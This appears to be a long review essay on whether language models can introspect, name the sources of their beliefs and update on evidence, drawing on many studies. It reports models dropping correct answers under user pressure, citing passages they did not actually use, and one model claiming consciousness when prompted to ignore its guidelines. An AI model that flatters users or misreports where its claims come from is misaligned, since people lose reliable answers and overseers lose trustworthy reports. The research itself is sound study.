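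Detecting an injected concept does require privileged access, since the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's injection trials were also the only unusual ones, so "something is odd" would have been just as accurate as "someone altered my activations". They added a third kind of trial with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

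Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. They still couldn't distinguish the two cases when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama chose "injection" too often, and Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-option test.

This is good evidence that the reports aren't specifically about altered activations. It is weaker evidence that the models can't observe their own states, because telling a model it is obsessed with bread probably makes the network represent bread more strongly. The model might detect this correctly and be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They also say passing their three-way test wouldn't prove second-order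 computation.

For someone who wants an explanation, the lack of precision matters more than the lack of a second-order representation. A smoke alarm doesn't represent the fact that it is detecting smoke, but it is still useful if it goes off only when there is smoke. If it also goes off for shower steam, it is much less useful for finding out what is wrong.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a December review of the first year of this research, is mostly sceptical. Shiller repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models and tested how far other explanations could account for the results. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection. The most promising candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, but outsiders can't run these tests on them without access to the activations. Shiller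 therefore thinks researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different. That seems fair, because Lindsey's results came from Claude models and several open models have since produced similar results that can be explained without introspection.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Another way to look for privileged access is to have a model predict its own behaviour and see whether it does better than an outsider. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the best-known attempt, by Felix Binder and colleagues in 2024. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, although both had learned from examples of that behaviour. They concluded that the first model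 was using information those examples didn't contain.

*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* also reports limits. Models had trouble predicting long outputs such as stories, and learning to predict themselves didn't make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Song and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in a separate 2025 paper, which compared models' stated judgements about language with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. If a model says a sentence is ungrammatical, it should also tend to assign that sentence a low probability. The judgements did follow the probabilities to some extent, but they matched a model's own probabilities no better than those of very similar models. Song and colleagues argue that a model is good at predicting any model similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself.

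The two results can be reconciled. Like the models trained to predict the effect of removing a hint, a model can predict its own answer by answering the question internally, which gives it an advantage over a model with different weights. But this method would predict an identical copy equally well, and it doesn't require the model to observe how it reached its answer. Lindsey similarly interprets the evidence as showing that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but not that they are aware of their own processing. Singh and colleagues also accept that such simulation could involve privileged access, but not second-order computation.

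A model can use simulation to predict what it would answer, but that prediction doesn't explain why it would give that answer. Similarly, a woman may know that she would order the fish without knowing whether she would choose it for the taste or because the steak is more expensive.

Reports of confidence have a similar limitation. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions like those in training, but on other subjects it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. A model that says it is sure Canberra is the capital of Australia may therefore be correctly reporting that it would give that answer nearly every time. But it would be just as sure of a mistake it always makes.

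Current models are also poor at describing themselves more generally. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes a quick December 2026 experiment in which leading models could usually identify their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own abilities. Letting models search the web and write code to test themselves hardly changed their answers. Variengien suspects that they rely more on text about earlier models than on evidence from their own behaviour.

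### From detecting a disturbance to knowing a reason

Even a model that detected and correctly named every injection might be unable to identify the reasons for its answers, because a concept can be active in a network without affecting the answer. If a user mentions her holiday in Sydney and then asks for Australia's capital, the network may represent Sydney strongly and still answer "Canberra" for unrelated reasons. To give its motivating reason, a model would have to report which active representations led to the answer. These experiments only required it to report that a representation was present.

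The Dallas example, in which one route to "Austin" went through Texas and a shortcut bypassed it, suggests an experiment that could test this. Researchers could control which route produced the answer and see whether the model's explanation changed accordingly:

1. In half of the runs, block the route through Texas while the model answers. In the other half, block the shortcut. Keep only the runs in which it still says "Austin".
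2. Stop interfering, and ask whether it worked out the answer from the state or simply recalled it.
3. Give the same conversations to another model and ask it the same question about the first model.
4. In further runs, leave the pattern for Texas active but prevent it from influencing the answer.

The answer has to stay the same because otherwise it would reveal the route. If the model answered "Sacramento", for example, anyone could guess that California was involved. If every conversation reads the same, the other model can only guess, so any advantage the first model has would have to come from its internal states. The fourth step checks that the model isn't just naming whatever is active. If it reports using Texas when Texas was active but had no effect, it has named a thought that wasn't a reason for its answer.

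A model that passed could distinguish a conclusion it had worked out from a claim it had recalled, at least in this case. If it truthfully said that it had recalled "Austin", the user could still ask where it had learned that.

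## Can a model say where a belief came from?

A person can know that Austin is the capital of Texas without remembering where she learned it. Models are in the same position with nearly everything they know, because most of them never had a record of their sources in the first place. It is easier to tell whether an answer came from memory or from a document in the conversation, and models can sometimes do that.

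### Forgetting how one knows

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people shouldn't be expected to keep track of their original evidence for their beliefs. According to *Forget and Forgive* (2015), his reason was that this would fill the mind with a hugely wasteful amount of clutter. The woman in Sydney would have to remember a lesson, a teacher and perhaps a wall map for every capital she knows.

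This is sensible, but it makes it hard to say what now justifies her belief. Sakuragi's *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* discusses two cases from Alvin Goldman in which two people hold the same belief and have irreversibly forgotten their evidence, which was good in one case and bad in the other. Suppose one woman learned about Canberra from an atlas, and another from an uncle who makes things up. Thirty years later, both are sure, but neither remembers her source. If only their present states of mind matter, their beliefs seem equally justified, which is hard to accept.

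A common answer, preservationism, is that memory preserves a belief's justification along with the belief. On this view, the first woman's belief is still justified because it was justified when she formed it, and the second woman's never was. Egeland (2020), in *Against overconfidence*, argues for replacing preservationism with access internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes two other answers. Reliabilists say that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed it or keeps it in place. Others say that seeming to remember something is a reason to believe it, unless there is reason for doubt. But the second woman also seems to remember that Canberra is the capital, so this answer may wrongly count her belief as justified. McGrath, in *Memory and epistemic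 conservatism*, rejects preservationism and defends a qualified form of conservatism, roughly the view that already holding a belief gives a person some reason to keep it.

On most of these views, people can be justified in a belief without being able to name its source. So a model's inability to say where it learned about Canberra doesn't prove that its belief is groundless. But the visitor who asks "where did you get that?" wants to know whether the belief came from a source like the atlas or one like the uncle. "I just remember it" doesn't tell him, because both women could truthfully say it.

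### How people work out a source

When people do name a source, they have often inferred it. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and research by Marcia Johnson and others suggests that memories don't include a record of their origin. People judge the origin from the memory's qualities, such as how much sensory detail it has and what else comes to mind with it. If they remember the sound of a voice, they may conclude that someone told them. People can get this wrong, for example by hearing news from a friend and later reporting that it was on television.

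People can also remember a fact but forget when and where they learned it, which psychologists call source amnesia. They distinguish memory for facts from memory for events in one's own life, and source amnesia affects only the second. Nearly everyone has a mild form of it for most of what they learned at school.

A source judgement can therefore be an inference and still use information that an outsider lacks. The woman's friend can guess that she learned about Canberra at school, because most Australians do, but only she can notice that the word reminds her of a green wall map. In a model, we should likewise look for source judgements that use information an outsider doesn't have.

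### What training leaves behind

In its simplest form, a step of training changes a network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L(x_i),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_B$ are the texts processed in that step, $\nabla L(x_i)$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the prediction errors on text $x_i$ worse, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The algorithm averages the changes for all the texts and adds the result to the weights. It then does the same with the next batch. Nothing in this procedure records which text was responsible for which part of the change, just as a bank balance doesn't show which deposits produced it.

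A model can still pick up clues about sources, because texts often mention where their claims come from and some web pages repeat their own titles. It can use these clues much as people use the qualities of a memory to judge where it came from. But the results have been poor. *CITE PRETRAIN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots without a search tool invented most of their references, up to 91.4% in one case. Those chatbots are old, but the figures show that a model can easily learn the form of a reference without learning which sources it was trained on.

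A model's belief also usually has no single source. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* describes the answers models acquire in pretraining as based only on "hearsay". In the group's experiments, models formed their initial judgements by aggregating the views in their training texts, and the combination could be inconsistent even when each text was consistent. If a model is asked where it learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, its most accurate answer may be that thousands of pages in its training data contained this fact.

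### Document or memory?

A model has more to go on when the question is whether it took an answer from a document in the conversation. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights a one-sentence document and a factual question, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The facts covered capitals, chemical symbols, authors, inventors and the like. For the capital of France, the documents included these:

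| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

The models had instructions to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs that matched this expected pattern (92 to 100% in most conditions), so the percentages that follow don't measure how often such reports are right. The study aimed to find out how a model produces these reports.

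The model might work out where its answer came from in three ways. It might check the document again for the answer. It might judge whether the answer fits what it already knows. Or it might use a trace of how it had answered, left in the keys and values stored while it was answering.

To test the first, the researchers gave a model a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo". They then replaced the stored values for the document with those for an irrelevant sentence, leaving the values for the question and answer alone. When asked for its source, the model still named the document. It could also quote the new sentence, so it had access to the replacement. The researchers also tried the reverse edit. After a model had answered from memory, they inserted a document that stated the answer. None of these edits changed any of the four models' reports.

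The next experiment used two runs in which a model answered "Paris", once after reading a document that said so and once after reading about the snow. The researchers copied the stored keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other. The words and the document stayed the same, but every report of where the answer came from switched to match the run that the keys and values were copied from. Copying them from a run of the same type changed nothing. This counts against the second candidate as well, because "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well in both runs.

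In the two smaller models, the researchers could also change the report directly, much as in concept injection. They added or subtracted the average difference between the values stored after supporting documents and those stored after irrelevant ones. At three times its natural size, this change reversed 98.9 to 100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The direction of this difference at each layer, together with a matching direction for the keys, also accounted for most of the effect of copying a whole run. Copying only the components along these directions reversed nearly all the reports, and copying everything else reversed almost none.

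These results are unusually favorable to the hopeful view of self-reports. The report depends on an internal state that a reader of the conversation can't see, as Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality require. The result also held for longer Wikipedia passages, where 97.2 to 100% of reports followed the copied values.

The trace might record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was available. If the document says that Paris is the capital of France, a model that has already learned this could read the sentence, answer from memory and report the document as its source. Afendulev and colleagues do not settle which of the two the trace records. They did find that applying the same direction while a model was answering often changed the source it answered from, even against instructions. It moved 71% and 51% of the two models' answers from the document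 to memory, and 85% and 73% from memory to the document. The direction therefore has something to do with choosing a source. But a signal that a good document is available might have the same effect, since it would make the model more likely to use the document.

### Citing a document the model didn't use

The difference between having a document and using it matters for chatbots that search for documents and cite them. A citation indicates that a passage supports a claim, and usually also implies that the claim came from that passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether claims did come from the passages. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had been given, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model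 repeated the false value, and from memory if it gave the original value again.

In one case, the altered passages implied that *Smokey and the Bandit* dated from 1952. The model gave the true date, 1977, but cited three of those passages anyway. In another, it repeated the altered passages' claim that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967. That date is plainly wrong, but the citation correctly identifies where the model got it.

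| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, cited | Of claims from the passages, cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

All but the two smallest models cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not show that a model had used the passage it cited. The two smallest models often gave no citations at all.

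The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years out and 17.6% when it was more than a century out. The smaller changes are a better guide, because a model is right to reject a wildly wrong date and might well have relied on the passage if nobody had altered it. In about a quarter of all cases, the same model reported the altered value but objected to it, for example by saying that a television series' 2029 end date was probably a mistake. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. An earlier version of the test roughly doubled the measured rates by leaving the true dates in the passages' titles, where models could read them.

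Software that checks citations usually tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such checks were no better than chance at identifying claims a model had made from memory, and they attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That explanation fits ordinary use, where the passage does support the claim and the check rightly passes. It fits their own test less well, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the claim and a competent checker should have noticed. The chance-level result seems to reflect weaknesses in the checkers more than the way models choose citations.

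The best signal found was how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed date. But it mainly showed whether the model could produce the answer without the passages. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, 13.2% came from memory when passages were available, compared with 2.9% of the 205 it couldn't produce. In most of the 220 cases, the model followed the altered passage even though it could produce the date from memory.

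Both studies have trouble separating what a model had available from what it used, but their methods could be combined. Abbas and colleagues have cases in which a model answered from memory even though a relevant passage was present. Afendulev and colleagues have a question that asks a model about its sources, and a way to show what the reply depends on. If the models in Abbas and colleagues' cases were asked that question and said "from memory", despite having cited the passages, that would be evidence that the internal trace records what the model used and that the citations do not reflect it.

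### Tracing a belief from outside

Reporting "my own knowledge" doesn't answer the visitor's question about Canberra. If the developer has published the training data, researchers can search it to find out where the knowledge came from.

One method is the influence function, which estimates how a model's output would change if it had trained slightly more on a particular text. For a training text $z$ and an output $q$, a common version is

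$$\text{influence}(z, q) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z).$$

The first term is the direction that makes $q$ more likely, and the last is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights. $H$ describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move in each direction, so its inverse amplifies changes that raise the error only slightly. The score is high when learning $z$ also makes the model more likely to write $q$. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEBUGLM* that such methods require a lot of computation for large models and can become unstable when training has several stages with different data and aims.

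Another method is to search the training data for text that matches the model's response. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open models by finding word-for-word matches. A match shows that the model processed those words in training, but not that it learned the claim from them.

The two methods can correctly pick out different texts. A page about Canada that says "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" may help a model learn how to complete sentences about capitals, and so make "Canberra" more likely, without mentioning Australia. An encyclopedia entry that states that Canberra is the capital of Australia may have had hardly any influence, because the model could already predict its text. The page about Canada is part of the explanatory reason for the belief, and the encyclopedia entry supplies a normative reason. Neither method alone finds a text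 that both helped cause the belief and supports it.

Matching text can also be irrelevant. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google and searched for the answers in the 97 million documents used to train a family of small open models. They found a document containing the answer's words for 73.9% of the questions, but after another model checked the context, only 66.2% had a document that answered the question. For a question about who a Justin Bieber song describes, the listed answer was Rihanna, but the matching page was about Icelandic musicians who had worked with her.

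A model may have learned nothing from a page, even if the page answers the question. The largest models in the study had 2.2 billion weights, and without help they answered only about a quarter of the questions whose answers were in their training data. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. This fits the idea that a model usually learns a fact from many texts, though common facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons.

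### Where "as an AI language model" came from

Researchers can do better if they can also examine the model at different stages of training. Šekrst (2026) did this in *Who Put the I in AI?* for statements models make about their own minds, such as the denial that they have feelings. Šekrst counted phrases in four bodies of training text and gave small open models the same forty test items at many points in their training.

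The phrase "as an AI language model" never appeared in the 383 billion tokens of one pretraining collection, and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in another. In the example conversations used for the first stage of post-training, it appeared about 2,664 times per billion. The predictions of a model with a billion weights changed at the same stage. After pretraining, it gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on the conversations, it gave "feelings" a probability of 0.246. Before training on them, it had overwhelmingly predicted "access", as in "I don't have access", which is much more common in ordinary writing.

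In the next stage, the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This reduced how often it claimed to be conscious when asked directly, from 25.2% to 12.4%. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When prompted to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25.

This is a better explanation than a text match, because it shows when the sentence entered the training data and that the model's behaviour changed with it. If a user asked this model why it believes it has no feelings, an informative answer would be that someone put thousands of denials that it has feelings into its training conversations. The model might instead answer that it is only a program, which may be a respectable argument but is less informative.

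Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence for what it says only if it is about the system that produces it and the reported state helped to produce it. Nothing in how these models were trained shows that a reported state helped to produce the report, since the people who chose between replies saw only the words. By the same reasoning, a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Šekrst concedes that an internal state may still contribute to a report even when we know where its wording came from, since people learn to talk about their feelings too. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so the details may not apply to the much larger ones people use.

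### Training a model to name its sources

Developers could also teach a model its sources during training. Huang and colleagues continued training existing models on documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific archives, and on invented documents that no model could have seen. In the simplest version, they put each document's title at the end of its text. In a more active version, they also trained the model to answer questions about a named document's contents and to attribute answers to the right title.

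The table shows what share of a 7-billion-weight model's citations were correct when it answered without access to any documents.

| Documents | Titles only | Titles and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Other web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Wikipedia is the exception because its titles are easy to guess. A model that has just written about Canberra can cite "Canberra" and will often be right. To test how much guessing explained correct citations of other sources, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents alone and sorted its answers by how strongly they suggested the right title. About 40% of its citations were correct even when many of the 6,822 possible titles matched the answer more closely than the right one did. The model had evidently learned which document went with which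 fact.

When the researchers repeated the documents with their titles, the model learned to name the title of a complete document but not the source of its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 74.6% on the first task and fell from 7.8% to 6.0% on the second. With practice, it reached 95.2% at naming titles and 54.2% at naming the sources of its answers.

Mo and colleagues taught models to name the dataset behind a response. They assigned a tag to each of five datasets, on topics such as medical advice and fictional authors, and trained two models with 8 billion parameters to add the matching tag to their responses whenever a special marker preceded the question. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. But a much smaller, separate model trained only to sort the responses by dataset scored about 98%. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the tags are not evidence that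 the models have special knowledge of their own history.

Mo and colleagues reply that their models kept naming the right dataset even when they could answer only with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test, while the accuracy of the outside methods fell sharply. They conclude that the tags are tied to the knowledge itself. However, the outside methods saw only the letter, which carries almost no information about its source, whereas the model could also read the question. A question about a patient's symptoms points to the medical dataset whatever the answer, so a fairer comparison would have given the outside methods the question too. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags, which would make invented claims look well sourced.

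### Is a source label knowledge of one's grounds?

A model that learned its source labels may still be able to say where a belief came from. Suppose the woman's mother, who is reliable, tells her that she got her belief about Canberra from Miss Hart's wall map. The woman now knows where her belief came from. She knows it from testimony rather than from remembering the lesson, but the visitor can still follow up her answer.

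Training can attach a source label to a fact the model already believes. Huang and colleagues began with models that had finished their original pretraining, which had presumably already taught them many of the Wikipedia facts from all sorts of pages. If such a model now cites an encyclopedia article for Canberra, the article supports the claim and the model did train on it. But the model probably believed the claim already, like the woman who cites the federal parliament for something she has believed since she was nine. Only the invented documents avoid this problem, since the model couldn't have got those facts anywhere else. Even then, it may have learned some of them mainly from the practice questions that another model wrote about the document.

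Mo and colleagues' tags have the same weakness. A model may have learned a piece of medical advice before it was trained on the medical dataset, and would still give that dataset's tag because the question is medical. A developer can use the tag to see which dataset the response resembles, which helps her find and remove bad data, but she can't infer from it that removing the dataset would remove the belief.

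A researcher could test whether a label reflects the origin of a belief or just the latest association. She could train a model on an untitled document that states an invented fact, check that the model has learned it, and then train the model on a titled document that states the same fact. If the model then said it first learned the fact from the titled document, it would be wrong, but its citation would pass every check for support because that document does state the fact. Neither training method would teach the model to avoid this error.

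Even a true account of a belief's origin may not give the ground on which the belief now rests. Preservationists would care whether a model learned its geography from an atlas or from someone who lied. On the dispositional account of basing, a belief rests on a source if losing that source would make the believer reconsider. If the woman found out that Miss Hart's map was a hoax, she would probably look Canberra up. A model that can name the map might be told of the hoax and still assert the claim as before.

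## Do a model's beliefs change when the reasons change?

If the woman in Sydney hears that Miss Hart's map was a hoax, she loses a reason for believing that Canberra is the capital, though nobody has given her a reason to think it isn't. She should become a little less sure. If she finds an official document that names another city, she should become much less sure. But if the visitor only asks "are you sure?", her evidence hasn't changed, so her belief shouldn't change either. Researchers can give a language model cases like these and see how its answers change, without relying on its explanations.

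### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of reasons-responsiveness in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for their actions. It combines receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the ability to act on them. A man who sees that he ought to leave a party but stays is receptive but, on this occasion, not reactive.

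Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, explains that weak reasons-responsiveness requires only that, in at least one other possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. The man at the party meets this requirement if he would leave on smelling smoke.

The same distinction applies to beliefs, because a person can recognise a reason against a belief and still hold it. A gambler may admit that the last ten spins of a roulette wheel have no bearing on the next one, and still feel certain that red is due.

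### Must a belief respond to evidence?

Flores argues in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* that believing a claim requires the capacity to revise that belief rationally when evidence comes in. The argument starts from what the word "belief" is for. People need to know which of one another's attitudes they can change by offering evidence, and calling an attitude a belief marks it as one of these. Threats, bullying and appeals to emotion can also change minds, but they don't support the claim.

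Imagining is different, because someone marking essays in her flat can imagine that she is on a tropical beach, and seeing the essays doesn't stop her. Some simple animal behaviour also falls short of belief. Certain caterpillars find food by climbing towards the light, and if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve.

An obvious objection is that people keep political and religious beliefs, and even delusions, despite strong evidence against them. Flores replies that they may have the capacity to respond to the evidence while something else masks it, such as a wish to go on believing. Patients with delusions often work hard to avoid counter-evidence, which would be odd if it couldn't affect them, and some give up their delusions in therapy. The view implies that an attitude that can't be revised at all isn't a belief, however much it resembles one in other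 ways.

Masks make the view harder to test, because a defender can blame a mask whenever someone ignores evidence. The therapy cases are convincing because the patients did eventually respond. Anyone who claims that models are responsive to evidence should likewise be able to say under what conditions a model that ignores evidence would change its answer. Flores also notes that Conor McHugh sets a higher standard for being *responsible* for a belief, which requires the believer to recognise and react to the reasons she has sufficiently often.

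### How far a belief should move

Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% to the claim that an embassy opens on Saturdays. The visitor then reports that he found its doors locked last Saturday. That could happen even if the claim is true, perhaps because of a holiday, but suppose it is four times likelier if the claim is false. With $C$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

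$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{4} = 1.$$

The odds are now even, so the model should be at 50%. If the visitor has no information and just asks "are you sure?", his question is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The last factor is then 1, and the model should stay at 80%. (If users mostly ask this when an answer is wrong, the question is itself weak evidence.)

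| Kind of model | After the report of locked doors | After a bare "are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to reasons | 50% | 80% |
| Yields to pressure | 50% | 50% |
| Stubborn | 80% | 80% |

An experimenter needs to test a model with both good evidence and empty challenges. A model that yields to pressure looks rational if she uses only good evidence, and a stubborn model looks rational if she uses only empty challenges.

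Bayes' rule also implies that a believer can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her confidence on average. Suppose a model is 80% confident that the embassy opens on Saturdays, and the chance of finding the doors locked is 20% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. The model should then expect locked doors with a probability of 32%, which would lower its confidence to 50%, and open doors with a probability of 68%, which would raise it to about 94%. The weighted average is still 80%. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to define belief entrenchment. If a model's revisions are predictable from its starting opinion, for example because it nearly always becomes surer of whatever it first thought, something other than new evidence is driving them.

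These rules may not apply to a model at all. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because it isn't subject to such norms. The paper focuses on coherence norms, which require the beliefs someone holds at one time to fit together.

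On this view, whether a model's internal states count as beliefs depends on how developers trained it. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a purely pretrained model only need to help predict text, whether or not they are true. If developers then reward truthful answers, truth can become a standard for those states, which makes them beliefs. But human raters also reward answers they find agreeable, so by the same reasoning, pleasing the user could become a standard too.

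### Pressure, evidence and a ready-made answer

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in both ways. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model had answered wrongly, it received a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

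| Model | Dropped a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after the note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen did much better. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because a model's right and wrong answers came from different questions. The test also doesn't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of suggesting an answer. The user's challenge names a wrong answer, and many of the notes presumably contain the right one, so a model that copied the latest answer it was given would seem to update rationally.

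Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separates the effect of challenging a model from the effect of giving it an answer. The main results concern 81 questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and still got wrong when asked again. Further rounds of asking corrected two of them, while starting a fresh conversation or allowing the model to abstain corrected none. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. Plausible wrong answers were also persuasive. Saying only "I think that's wrong" almost never corrected an error, but it unsettled answers that had been right.

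Tran also gave several small models a sentence retrieved by a search program. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76% of persistent errors, compared with at most 12% for those that didn't. Models can reasonably ignore a sentence without the answer, since it may be irrelevant. But those sentences also made models abandon up to 70% of their correct answers, which means the models were reacting to whatever text they were given more than weighing its support for an answer.

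### Who makes the claim

Larger and more recent models are more selective about whose claims they follow. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. The researchers added a claim supporting a tempting wrong option and varied who made it. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when told it had a better record. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

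The models seem to respond to reasons, or at least to apparent ones. Most of them shifted nearly as much when a user merely said that a tool had returned the answer as when the tool itself returned it, although anyone can type such a sentence. The models also deferred somewhat to the user, since an unsupported claim persuaded them more when it came from the user than from an unspecified third party. *BASIL* (2025), an earlier test of sycophancy, was designed with this difference in mind.

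Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models were trying to please the user by telling them in some runs that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's mistaken belief had about as much influence as before. This is evidence against a calculated attempt to please, but a habit that models acquired by pleasing raters in training might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

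Comparing the two Claude models shows why a low rate of sycophancy can mislead. In a version where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and a credible source 27%. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 seems far less sycophantic, but credibility raised how often it followed a suggestion by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may just have been surer of its answers, though half of them were wrong.

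Deference to users and trust in credible sources also seem to depend on some of the same weights. When Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small models, the models became less willing to accept claims from credible sources, even correct ones. When the researchers repeated the selection using only credible sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70 to 85% agreement, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete.

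Training a model against sycophancy can therefore make it worse at correcting its errors. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often, but its rate of correcting errors after reading a note fell by 53.7 points. Training for both resistance and correction worked better, though not on every set of questions. Reasoning before answering may avoid some of this damage. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), it nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet's tendency to go along with the slant of a question, while the model's agreement still rose with supporting evidence and fell with refuting evidence.

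### Defending an answer it can see

A model can resist changing its answer to a question or change it readily, depending on what the prompt shows. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. A second prompt offered advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. The researchers invented this advice so they could control whether it agreed with Gemma's first answer. In some runs the second prompt displayed that answer, and in others it showed "xx" instead.

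Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of runs when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, since it had worked the answer out from the same question. Yet when the answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, its confidence was on average 21 points above the ideal figure. If answers are commitments, some resistance to changing them is reasonable, but that doesn't justify greater confidence in them.

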